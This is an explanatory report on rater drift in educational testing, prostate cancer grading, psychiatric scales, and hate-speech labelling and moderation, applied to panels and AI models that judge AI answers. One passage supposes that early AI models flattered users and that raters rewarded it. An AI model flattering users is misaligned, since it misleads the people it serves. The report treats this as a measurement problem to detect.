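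Some anchors age faster than others. An answer about vaccine rules in 2021 may look careless by 2026 because the facts have changed, and a lower score would then not be evidence about the panel's values. TIMSS considers deleting a question from its data if pupils' results on it are very different from the previous cycle, but reviewers need several kinds of evidence before they do so. That caution matters even more with moral anchors, because an evaluator who discards every anchor whose score has changed will also discard the evidence of drift.

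### A chain of years or one direct link

When old anchors drop out and new ones come in, the evaluator can link each year to the one before. In TIMSS, for example, statisticians analysed the 2019 and 2023 data together and then placed the 2023 results on the programme's long-running scale (TIMSS, 2024). NAEP also compares adjacent assessments, which can be years apart. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers from 2012 that scorers rescored in 2020.

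Every link adds some link error, the uncertainty from putting two rounds on one scale through a limited set of anchors. If each link has an independent error of 0.1 points, the errors add up as squares:

error after five links = √(5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.22

If the panel in year 6 instead rates the original anchors from year 1, there is one link, with an error of 0.1.

Errors that all go in the same direction are worse, because five errors of 0.1 then add up to 0.5. This can happen when a programme acts only on drift that exceeds a limit. In the earlier t example with 200 papers, a drift of 0.02 points a year would stay within the limit about four times out of five. After five years the drift would total 0.10 points, and a direct comparison with the first year's papers would probably reveal it, with a t of about −2.4.

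Direct links use five-year-old anchors, so ageing affects them most. With the figures above, the direct link is still more accurate unless ageing has shifted its result by more than about 0.2 points. Since stored answers cost almost nothing to keep, an evaluator can have the panel rate both last year's anchors and the originals. If the errors are independent, the direct and chained estimates will typically differ by about 0.24 points by chance, so a gap of half a point or more would suggest that some anchors have aged or that small errors have accumulated along the chain.

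### Keeping the first panel's mistakes

NCES describes the purpose of trend scoring as "scoring consistently with how items were scored in previous years." New scorers therefore have to match earlier scoring decisions, even mistaken ones. If earlier scorers gave credit for a muddled explanation of gravity, the new scorers have to give credit for it too, or the results can't be compared across years.

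In mathematics and science this is a minor drawback, because subject experts review the scoring guides and can usually say what a correct answer is. It could be much more serious for a values panel. Suppose the first panel gave high marks to answers that flatter the user, because few people had yet noticed that models did this. An evaluator who retrains every later panel to match those marks will teach people to overlook flattery. If the evaluator adjusts the scores instead, the raw ratings will still show the later panel's objection. That is a good reason to publish the unadjusted means and the anchor scores next to the adjusted trend.

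A later panel can also rate all the old answers by its own standard, which gives a second trend line that extends back to the earlier results. If the newer model scores higher by both standards, the drift doesn't affect the conclusion that it improved. If it scores higher only by the old standard, the apparent improvement depends on a view that the present panel no longer holds.

### What to store for AI answers

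To rescore old answers, an evaluator needs the complete item as the first panel saw it: the user's question, any earlier turns, and the answer with its original formatting. The evaluator also needs the exact instructions, rating scale and screen layout, because a change in any of them could be mistaken for a change in the raters. The model's name and version are useful for analysis, but raters shouldn't see them.

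The evaluator has to store each rating separately, with an anonymous rater code, the date and its position in the sequence. An average of 7.0 can't show how much two members of the same panel disagreed, and without that baseline nobody can judge whether a later disagreement is unusual. Some answers need ratings from two separate groups of first-year members. The evaluator should also keep the score distribution for all the first year's answers, not only the anchors, because reweighting depends on it.

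NAEP's staff record how scorers handled unexpected kinds of answer, and the next team reviews that record before starting. A values panel that scores against a written policy would need the same kind of record. For a panel that gives its own opinions, short written reasons would be more useful, because they could show whether an anchor's score fell because members now dislike its tone or because its facts are out of date.

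An evaluator who has saved a model's weights and settings can have it answer the same questions again years later, whereas schools can't retest the fourth-graders of 2019 as they were then. The new answers will be worded differently, so panel members can't recognise them, but their average quality should be the same. They add some random variation, and outdated facts can still reveal that they come from an old model. The evaluator would also have to keep the questions private, because developers might otherwise train newer models on them.

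## Biopsy grades and symptom scales in medicine

Prostate cancer grading is one of the best-documented cases of rater drift because hospitals keep biopsy slides for decades, so a pathologist can grade the same tissue again long after the first diagnosis. Researchers can also find out which patients later died of the cancer, an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's grading standard.

### The same slides ten years later

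The Gleason score measures how abnormal a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. In its original form, a pathologist compares the arrangement of the glands with five patterns, numbered from 1 (nearly normal) to 5 (hardly any recognisable glands), and adds the numbers of the two most common patterns. A tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. Totals run from 2 to 10, and doctors rely on them when deciding whether to treat a cancer or monitor it. Pathologists judge the patterns by eye, and according to *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, the boundaries between grades remain subjective despite many attempts at consensus.

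For *Prostate cancer and the Will Rogers phenomenon* (Albertsen and colleagues, 2005), an experienced pathologist re-read biopsy slides from 1,858 men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. The re-reading took place in 2002–2004, and the pathologist could not see the original scores. According to *Are historical studies relevant in the setting of grade migration?*, an editorial in a urology journal, 55% of the samples got a higher score, 14% a lower one and 31% the same. The mean rose from 5.95 to 6.8. If pathologists were only inconsistent, about as many scores should have fallen as risen.

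One unusually strict reader could have produced the same result. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* (2023), a review of re-reading studies, includes one that avoids this problem. Two pathologists re-read slides they had graded themselves about ten years earlier, again without seeing the old scores. They moved 8 of 23 biopsies to a higher category and 2 to a lower one. Among 15 surgical specimens, they raised 2 and lowered none. The sample is small, but if rises and falls were equally likely, 12 changes would split this unevenly only about 4% of the time, so the two pathologists had probably become stricter.

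Grades also rose in ProtecT, a British trial that recruited men between 1999 and 2010. Oxley, Simpkin and colleagues, in *Gleason drift in the NIHR Protect study* (2015), sorted 3,282 biopsies containing cancer into four categories: 3 + 3 or lower, 3 + 4, 4 + 3, and 4 + 4 or higher. The odds of a higher category rose by 4.9% a year. At that rate, if 30% of biopsies were above the lowest category at the start, 41% would be above it ten years later. Oxley and colleagues interpret this as drift from 3 + 3 to 3 + 4, since the share at 4 + 3 or above didn't change significantly. They found that the drift was smaller than in the rest of England, though the records there were incomplete.

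ProtecT's trend comes from different men each year, so the cancers themselves might have changed. That explanation is less plausible for a Swedish registry study that covered 97,168 men from 1998 to 2011, because doctors were finding cancers earlier, which should have lowered the grades. But according to the urology editorial, the share scoring 7 or more rose from 16% to 40% among men with early tumours and only moderately raised levels of PSA, a protein doctors measure in the blood.

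### How both groups can seem to improve

The re-reading by Albertsen and colleagues also made the death rate look lower, even though the men and the number of deaths were the same. They calculated the death rate at each Gleason score, once with the old scores and once with the new ones, and applied both sets of rates to the same mix of scores. The overall rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years with the old scores and 1.50 with the new ones, 28% lower.

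This happened because men whose scores went from 6 to 7 tended to have more dangerous cancers than the men who stayed at 6, but less dangerous ones than the men already at 7. Moving them therefore lowered the death rate in both groups. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American comedian's joke that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

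The same thing can happen in an evaluation of AI. Suppose a panel scores seven answers for harm, with higher scores meaning more harm, and then sorts them into mild and serious. A year later the panel has become stricter about what counts as mild, and it moves the answer with a score of 4 from mild to serious.

| Category | Year 1 | Average | Year 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 |
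| Serious | 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 6.25 |
| All answers | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 4.43 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 4.43 |

An evaluator who published only the averages within each category would report that both mild and serious failures had become less harmful, though no answer changed. Both averages fall whenever the reclassified answer is above the average of the category it leaves and below the average of the one it joins. The same could happen with a measure that isn't subjective, such as the number of user complaints per answer.

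Changes in grading have complicated comparisons between decades. The editorial describes how Cazzaniga and colleagues compared men in a Scandinavian trial from the 1990s with Swedish men diagnosed in 2005–2006. At similar grades, the later group's death rate from all causes was about a third lower. Most of the gap closed when the researchers compared each grade in the 1990s group with the next grade up in the later group. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a change in grading, though better treatment may also have contributed.

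The overall average in the table reveals the illusion, so an evaluator should publish that average along with the number of answers in each category. Re-sorting the old answers by the new rule also reveals it, if those answers were kept.

### Drift and deliberate revision

Some of the change in Gleason scores was deliberate. A 2005 conference of the International Society of Urological Pathology dropped patterns 1 and 2, according to *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*. The lowest score on a biopsy thus became 3 + 3 = 6. The conference also moved some appearances from pattern 3 to pattern 4. It told pathologists to report the highest pattern instead of the second most common one, as *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy* describes. In 2014 another conference introduced five grade groups, from group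 1 (a Gleason score of 6 or less) to group 5 (a score of 9 or 10).

The 2005 revision can't explain the results of Albertsen and colleagues, whose pathologist had finished by 2004, or those of the two pathologists who re-read their own slides in 2000. Pathologists had already grown reluctant to give low scores on biopsies, partly because surgery so often revealed a higher grade. A committee later wrote much of this habit into the rules.

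Analysts can mark a break in the results at the date of a written revision, although some people adopt the revision late and others have already anticipated it. Drift has no such date, so someone has to discover it by having raters score old material again.

To test whether the newer standard was better, three pathologists re-graded tumours from 812 American men diagnosed between 1984 and 2004, again without seeing the original scores. Among the men who had surgery, the original graders gave 392 a score of 6 or less, and four of those men developed lethal cancer, meaning that it spread to the bones or killed them. The new graders gave 206 a score of 6 or less, and none of them did.

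Any stricter standard will make the lowest category safer simply by letting fewer people into it. A fairer test is whether the new grades rank patients more accurately, because adding a point to every score wouldn't change the ranking. When one man developed lethal cancer within ten years and another didn't, the new grades for surgical specimens ranked the first man's cancer as worse about 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the original grades. With biopsies, the figures were 85% and 72%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and some of the improvement may come from extra care rather than the standard, because the three pathologists discussed every case on which they disagreed, which the original graders in many different hospitals presumably hadn't done.

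*Low-risk prostate lesions* describes a 2001 Swedish study in which 85 pathologists and trainees matched an expert panel's grade 70.5% of the time before a teaching session and 86.6% after it. Their grades also rose on balance, because undergrading fell more (from 22.5% to 9.4%) than overgrading (from 7.0% to 4.1%). The study shows that experts can teach a standard, but they could probably teach a bad one just as well, so better agreement is weak evidence that the standard is good.

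Evaluators can check some AI ratings against outcomes, as with the pathologists' grades. If a panel becomes harsher on overconfident medical advice, an evaluator can check whether its new scores better identify the answers that led people to make bad decisions. A reply about euthanasia has no such outcome, so the evaluator can only ask the panel for its reasons and judge whether they are good.

Whoever changes a standard should record the date, the new wording, the reason and some examples that would now get a different score, because the change can distort later comparisons. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* compares software with pathologists' original grades, and acknowledges that changes in the grading system during data collection may have made the pathologists look like worse predictors than they were.

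Raters should also score a stored set by both the old and new standards, much as national testing programs rescore old papers, because a simple conversion is unlikely to work for individual items. Of 221 surgical specimens originally scored 6, the three American pathologists left 80 at 6, raised 129 to 7, raised 10 higher than 7 and lowered 2. Adding a point to each old score would roughly correct the average but still get many individual scores wrong.

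The stored set also needs a date. The urological society maintains one, Pathology Imagebase, with grades that experts agreed on. *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* found less agreement with Imagebase than with another set of expert grades, and suggests one possible reason is that the Imagebase experts had set their standard in 2015.

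### Checking psychiatric raters

In most trials of treatments for depression or schizophrenia, the main result is a score that a rater gives after interviewing the patient. The patient's condition changes, so nobody can repeat the same interview a year later, but raters can rescore a recording of it, just as pathologists can regrade a biopsy slide.

Raters usually have to qualify before they start scoring. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale for schizophrenia covers thirty symptoms, each scored from 1 to 7. *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* describes one company's certificate for using it. Applicants score a videotaped interview, then see the expert score for each symptom and the reason for it. To pass, they need an intraclass correlation of 0.80 with the expert scores, which are set by four or five clinicians with at least five years' experience of the scale. *Training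 and Quality Assurance with the Brief Psychiatric Rating-Scale: "The Drift Busters"* (Ventura, 1993) describes a similar programme that uses videotapes and a manual tying the scores to specific behaviours. Trainees reached high agreement and maintained it, whether or not they had finished their doctorates.

Raters certified after training can later drift from the expert standard. *Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D* (Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues, 2011) compared 167 raters' scores on the Hamilton depression scale just after training and twelve months later. The intraclass correlation between raters fell only slightly, from 0.752 to 0.730, but agreement with the experts' scores dropped from 99.3% to 87%. An evaluator who tracked only the correlation would have missed most of the change. Rothman and colleagues, who worked for a firm that trains raters, found the drift in a limited subset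 of the group. Neither measure shows whether the raters' scores rose or fell, and agreement is likely to be highest right after training.

Some trials repeat their checks of rater agreement while they are running. *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* describes a trial in which a coordinator rescores each assessor's recorded interviews until the two agree more than 80% of the time. The coordinator repeats this every four to six months to limit drift.

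A much larger programme had a second person score interviews throughout. Targum and Catania (2019), in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, analysed 3,736 recordings from five trials. Remote raters scored each recording on a depression scale from 0 to 60 without knowing the site's score or the stage of treatment. Site scores averaged only 0.22 points higher than remote scores, and the intraclass correlation was 0.947. The two scores differed by more than 6 points in 6.7% of interviews. Supervisors phoned the raters who were often far off, and almost all of them improved. The trials removed the three who didn't.

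These results are encouraging, though both authors worked for a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The remote raters also scored only current interviews, so the comparison couldn't reveal drift that both groups shared.

The data also show why a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean worse rating. The correlation was 0.749 at the screening visit, when nearly all the patients were quite ill, and 0.966 at the end, when some had recovered and others hadn't. The typical error implied by these figures was similar, at about 2.6 and 2.2 points, but the patients were much more alike at screening. As AI models improve and their answers become more alike, a panel's correlation could fall in the same way even if its members rate as carefully as before.

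Of 63 depression trials published in two leading psychiatric journals between 1996 and 2000, only three reported anything about rater drift. Checks for drift can also be too small to be useful. In *Disentangling Anhedonia and Self-Stigma in Schizophrenia Using Bayesian Network Analysis* (Chai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists met regularly to watch for drift while assessing 447 patients, but they rated only three interviews in parallel. They reported an intraclass correlation of 0.92 with a range of 0.88 to 0.95. Three interviews can't support a range that narrow, and a standard calculation would put the lower end nearer 0.5. Chai and colleagues do advise caution because there were so few interviews.

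Another approach is to replace the local raters with a few central ones who interview patients by video or phone. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* estimates that 8 to 10 central raters could do the work of 60 to 75 local ones. A group this small is easier to train and recheck, but each rater's drift affects roughly a tenth of the scores instead of a seventieth.

Central raters can also remove an incentive. Trials admit only patients who are ill enough, and a clinic that needs to fill places may score borderline patients too high at the start. Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues (2010), in *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial*, had a local and a central rater separately interview the same patients. Of those whom the local raters scored as ill enough to enter, the central raters would have turned away 35%. Patients on placebo improved by 7.5 points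 according to the local raters and by 3.2 according to the central ones. If raters inflate the first score and then go back to scoring honestly, a patient who hasn't changed will seem to get better. (The lead author worked for a company that supplies central raters, and researchers dispute whether changes to the interviews make it easier to tell a drug from a placebo.)

Raters at an AI company would have the same incentive if they knew that the new model needed a 7.5 for release, so the company should not tell them the threshold.

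### When patients change their own scale

Patients also rate themselves, and their standards can change because of the illness or the treatment. Researchers call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the course had helped. The researchers suspected that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatic. The usual account divides response shift into three parts, each of which could affect people who rate AI values.

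Recalibration is a change in what the numbers on a scale mean to the person using it. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone who rates back pain at 5, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After having a kidney stone, the person rates the same back pain at 3. Similarly, a panel member who has read a chatbot's encouragement to a suicidal user may afterwards be more forgiving of a reply that is merely tactless. Anchor items can reveal this shift, but it may be uneven. Suppose the ratings of three anchors go from 2 to 4, from 5 to 6, and from 9 to 9. Subtracting the average rise of one point from every new rating would correct low ratings too little and high ratings too much. The evaluator would need a separate correction for each part of the scale.

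Reprioritisation is a change in how much each aspect matters. After a car crash causes lasting disability, good relationships may matter more to someone's quality of life than physical fitness. A panel may likewise come to care more about honesty than kindness. In the earlier example of this, the blunt answer gained 0.8 points and the kind one lost 0.6. If those two answers were the anchors, their average would rise by only 0.1 and the panel would look almost unchanged. The evaluator can detect the change by asking for separate honesty and kindness scores along with the overall score, and can then recalculate every total using either year's weights.

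Reconceptualisation is a change in what a person thinks a question is about. After a depression, someone may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health. A panel that once took "harmful" to mean dangerous instructions may later also include replies that encourage lonely users to depend on the chatbot. Correcting the old scores cannot fix this, because the first panel never judged the answers for dependence. The current panel would have to score both old and new answers, rating danger and dependence separately.

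To measure recalibration, researchers often ask patients to rate their earlier condition again from memory, which they call a then-test. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards, but on reflection thought the 8 should have been a 6. By his current standard, he had improved by one point instead of three. The method relies on memory, and people who expect a treatment to work may remember having been worse than they were. People who rate AI answers don't have this problem, because they can reread last year's answer instead of having to remember it.

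*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. Of these, 130 had detected some response shift, though only 793 of 4,868 individual tests were positive. Typical recalibration effects were 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and effects of the other two kinds of response shift rarely exceeded 0.15. If a panel's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations is 0.45 points, slightly more than the 0.4-point rise in this report's first example. Serious illness probably changes people's standards more than rating chatbots does, so a panel might shift less.

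A follow-up under the same title by Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024) put the average effect at 0.30. But it averaged the sizes of the effects and ignored their direction, so that figure isn't an average bias, and random error alone would have made it greater than zero. The chance of detecting a shift rose from 16% over less than a month to 27% over more than a year, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It varied more by method, from 14% of tests with statistical models of how the questions relate to each other to 30% with the then-test and 50% with regression methods.

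The direction of recalibration can also vary. Bulteau, Sauvaget and colleagues (2019), in *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect*, describe a trial of 155 patients in which recalibration made people overstate the symptoms they still had after treatment, so the treatment looked less effective than it was. The effect was stronger after psychotherapy than after medication. In a study of 320 adolescents, recalibration instead made the remaining symptoms look milder. An evaluator therefore can't apply another panel's correction, and may need separate corrections for panel members who had very different experiences between rounds.

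## Hate-speech labels and content moderation

People who label hate speech do much the same work as a panel that judges AI values. They read short texts and decide whether each one is morally acceptable, and they have no outside measure, such as an expert score or a death rate, to check their judgments against. Researchers use their labels to train and test software that detects abuse. Social media companies also employ content moderators, who decide whether a post stays up.

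### Labelling the same texts twice

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, recruited 30 native German speakers who were also fluent in English. The participants labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, half in each language, using only a one-sentence definition and two examples. Two to eight weeks later they labelled the same texts again, with half of them now in the other language. Twenty-eight people finished both rounds, and 22 of them labelled all the clear-cut check items correctly.

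Those 22 participants repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Individual rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest rate is odd because someone tossing a coin would match about half of their earlier labels. That person may have misread the answer options, whose order the researchers shuffled, or may have called most texts hateful in one round and hardly any in the other. An agreement rate alone can't show whether a participant was confused or changed their standard drastically.

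Abercrombie and colleagues found that people were slightly more consistent when a text switched language (76.9%) than when it stayed in the same language (72.3%). They had expected the opposite, because swearwords tend to feel weaker in a second language. If participants had been repeating labels from memory, identical wording should have helped them, so two weeks was probably long enough for them to forget most of their answers.

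Participants who returned after more than two weeks were no less consistent than those who returned sooner, but the study was too small to rule out a real drop. Individual consistency rates had a standard deviation of 15.7 points. If half the participants had returned early and half late, the difference between the halves would have had a standard error of nearly 7 points, so a ten-point drop could easily have been missed. Two earlier studies of other language tasks found that consistency fell as the interval grew, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month.

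In the 2025 follow-up, Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked contentious texts but found almost the same repeat rate for offensive language, 74.4%. The rate was similar for whether one sentence followed from another (72.6%) and somewhat lower for whether a text was positive or negative (69.2%). Few researchers check how often annotators agree with themselves. The team found only 56 papers that reported it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

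Inconsistent labels can make software look better than it is. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a program that detects toxic comments. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the analysts accounted for annotators' inconsistency.

### Why a group is steadier than its members

The majority label in the 2023 study stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, with a kappa of 0.77. A simple model shows why the group did better than its members. Suppose each person has a usual label for each text and gives it 85% of the time. The chance of giving the same label twice is then

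0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

which is the rate that Abercrombie and colleagues observed. If 18 of the 22 people usually call a text hateful and 4 usually don't, the expected number of "hateful" votes is 18 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.15 = 15.9, give or take about 1.7. The occasional slips mostly cancel out, and the majority almost never changes.

But if 12 people usually call the text hateful and 10 don't, the expected number of hateful votes in each round is 11.7, and either label is about equally likely to win. Pairs of participants agreed on only 64.2% of labels, so there were probably quite a few close votes, which kept the majority label from being even steadier.

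These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the group became harsher or milder. The majority label changed on about 11 texts. If all 11 had gone from "not hateful" to "hateful", the share of hateful texts would have risen by nearly 12 percentage points, but if six had gone one way and five the other, it would have changed by only one point. The study is therefore good evidence of inconsistency, but not evidence for or against a trend. Abercrombie and colleagues published all the labels, so anyone could count the changes in each direction.

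### Three students and 3,565 tweets

In a second study, agreement between annotators fell steeply over about ten weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students labeled sentiment (positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate), not hate speech. They completed a training batch of 65 tweets, then seven batches of 500.

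Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa assumes that chance agreement is one divided by the number of labels, here five, so two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent and hides most of the decline.

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute much of the decline to timing. The students worked separately, so one might label a tweet days after another.

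| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that students who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly, and that their standards can diverge more as the gap grows.

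The table fits this explanation poorly. Agreement drops sharply after the first minute and then stays at 0.80 for up to a day, but people's idea of a negative tweet doesn't change much between the first minute and the second. A kappa of 0.98 is also suspiciously high. Pairs of students agreed on more than 98% of these tweets, while the crowdworkers in the 2025 follow-up matched their own earlier sentiment labels only 69% of the time, though on harder texts. At 10 to 20 seconds per tweet, three people who label the same tweet within a minute are only a few tweets apart. The software hid their labels from each other, but they may have been sitting in the same room and talking.

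The gaps also grew as the project went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. The table pools all the batches, so the tweets with short gaps come mostly from the early weeks, when the students were fresh. The fifth batch, where kappa fell furthest, coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that academic pressure spread the work out and so reduced agreement, but busy students may also have taken less care. Separating the two explanations would require comparing short and long gaps within the same batch.

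Abdulmumin and colleagues also suspect that students were labelling without paying attention. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 near the end, most clearly for two of the three students. But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. In the finished dataset, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. An attentive person labelling tweets in random order would average runs of about 1.6 with those proportions, and 1.8 with 10% positive, 33% negative and 57% neutral. The longer runs could therefore mean that students had started to call more tweets neutral, which would be drift rather than inattention.

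Later tweets may also have been harder to label. Agreement didn't depend on a tweet's length or on how confidently software identified it as Setswana, but neither measures irony, which Abdulmumin and colleagues blame for many of the disagreements between "negative" and "neutral". Repeating some tweets from the first batch in the last one, without telling the students, would have held difficulty constant and shown which way each student's labels had shifted. Having everyone on a panel that judges AI rate at the same time might raise agreement within a round, but the standard could still change from year to year.

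### What long exposure does to moderators

Moderators may see more disturbing material in a week than most people see in a year. This exposure could make the same post bother them less (desensitisation) or more (sensitisation). Most of the research is about moderators' feelings, which could change without their decisions changing.

In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had 387 people, almost all with moderating experience, spend about 45 minutes choosing which offensive posts to remove. Those with more than two years' experience reported more stress afterwards (2.54 against 2.30 on a five-point scale) and more emotional distress (1.85 against 1.63). This may reflect sensitisation, but because the study compared different people, the groups may also have differed before they ever moderated anything. People who found the work unbearable may also have quit, which would make the gap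 look smaller than it is. Cook and colleagues analysed stress, fatigue and distress, but not whether experienced moderators removed more posts.

By contrast, police investigators interviewed for *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* said that their distress faded with repetition and returned only when they saw something new. Two were uncomfortable with this, and the interviews touched on whether it might alter investigators' sense of right and wrong. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which compares moderators with people who test AI systems for harmful behaviour, describes moderators trying to keep emotional distance at work while still reacting normally to distressing events elsewhere.

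Some longer studies are also about well-being. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, for example, tracked moderators' self-reported well-being for 18 months. Such reports can't show whether a moderator would still remove the same post.

The evidence on judgements comes mostly from short experiments. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, asked 2,622 Germans and Americans to act as moderators for eight invented posts each. Participants rated the later posts as less hateful than the first but were more willing to delete them.

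A person can come to see a post as less hateful and still become more likely to delete it, because the decision also depends on their threshold for deletion. Suppose a post seems 60 out of 100 for hatefulness and the person deletes anything above 65. If the same post later seems only 57 but the threshold has dropped to 50, the person now deletes it. If a panel rating AI answers changed in this way, an evaluator who asked only how harmful an answer is would conclude that the panel had become more lenient, while one who asked only whether it is acceptable would conclude that the panel had become stricter, so the panel should answer both questions.

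Reading eight posts in one survey is very different from moderating for years, and some of the change may come from contrast, since an insult looks mild after a call to kill someone. In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) link frequent exposure to lower sensitivity, using two national surveys and an experiment with 76 people. The survey results could also arise because people who mind hate speech less spend more time where it is common.

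*HateBuffer* also found that severity ratings can change without much change in the accuracy of moderation decisions. The software hides the group a comment attacks and softens the wording. In a moderation exercise with 80 people, those who saw the altered comments rated them as less severe but moderated about as accurately as the others, at 75% to 80%. They were no less tired or upset afterwards.

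Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested how working moderators judge truth rather than hate. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 news headlines were, did another task, and then rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, asking about accuracy the first time removed the illusory truth effect for false headlines.

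An anchor answer that contains a false claim could seem more accurate when the panel sees it again, and the evaluator might then think the panel had become more lenient in general. Members who judged the claim's accuracy the first time should be less affected, but this may not hold for a panel that waits a year, because the moderators saw the headlines again in the same session.

None of these experiments followed moderators' decisions about the same posts over months. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that long-term studies of moderators' exposure are limited, and draws instead on research about emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers. A platform could collect this data by putting old posts back into moderators' queues, provided it also recorded which policy was in force at each decision.

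### When the rules or the audits change

Moderators apply a written policy, so a policy change can alter their labels without any change in their own views. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, points out that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, introduced new definitions and thresholds for violations in January 2025, which makes figures from before and after hard to compare. A lower count of violations may only mean that Meta now permits more.

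Labels can also change when a company trains its reviewers differently. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content, by having reviewers label samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) show increases in the prevalence of nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. Meta attributes these increases largely to better training and new review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) give the same explanation for nudity on Instagram, where the estimate rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, perhaps with no change in what people posted or viewed. Having the retrained reviewers relabel an earlier sample would show how much of the increase came from the change in labelling.

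Quality audits encourage moderators to avoid whatever the auditors count as an error. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If the policy and the auditors' judgments change together, precision can stay the same while moderators remove quite different posts. Precision also excludes violations that moderators missed. Judging moderators by precision alone would encourage them to leave doubtful posts up, while judging them only by missed violations would encourage them to remove those posts.

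*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected labels for the same tweets under five designs of the rating task. One design showed all the options on one screen, for example, while another made hate speech and offensive language separate tasks. The design affected how well models trained on the labels performed. An evaluator who redesigned the rating page between two rounds could therefore mistake the effect of the new layout for rater drift.

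### How far raters differ in severity

A many-facet Rasch model can put raters of hate speech on the same kind of scale as examiners. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses this model to compare nine AI models with the 11,143 annotators of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The annotators answered ten questions about social media comments, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide.

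They use "severity" in the opposite sense to this report. Their statistical model subtracts a rater's severity from the score. In an exam a lower score is worse, but on the hate-speech scale a higher score means a more hateful comment, so their "severe" raters are the ones who flag less. With the sign reversed, all nine AI models were harsher than the median person. GPT-5.4 was at 0.18 logits and GPT-OSS 120B at 0.76, on a scale set by the human ratings. If a rater at zero had an even chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, GPT-5.4 would choose it 55% of the time and GPT-OSS 68%.

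Replacing one of these models with the other would shift the results considerably, even if the comments stayed the same. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be milder judges, with a correlation of 0.52. An evaluator who upgrades to a more capable AI judge might therefore see hate speech appear to decline only because the judge changed.

The order of the questions had a similarly large effect on some models. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the genocide question first and the sentiment question last, GPT-OSS became about 0.6 logits milder, which closed most of its gap with the human raters. The effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable models.

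The AI models' severity also varied by question, which a single severity figure doesn't show. The models were especially likely to label a comment hate speech overall, but generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters saw a call for genocide, compared with 11% of the AI models. On the overall hate-speech question, the AI models agreed with each other more than people did (0.86 compared with 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement), but all of them were harsher than the typical person.

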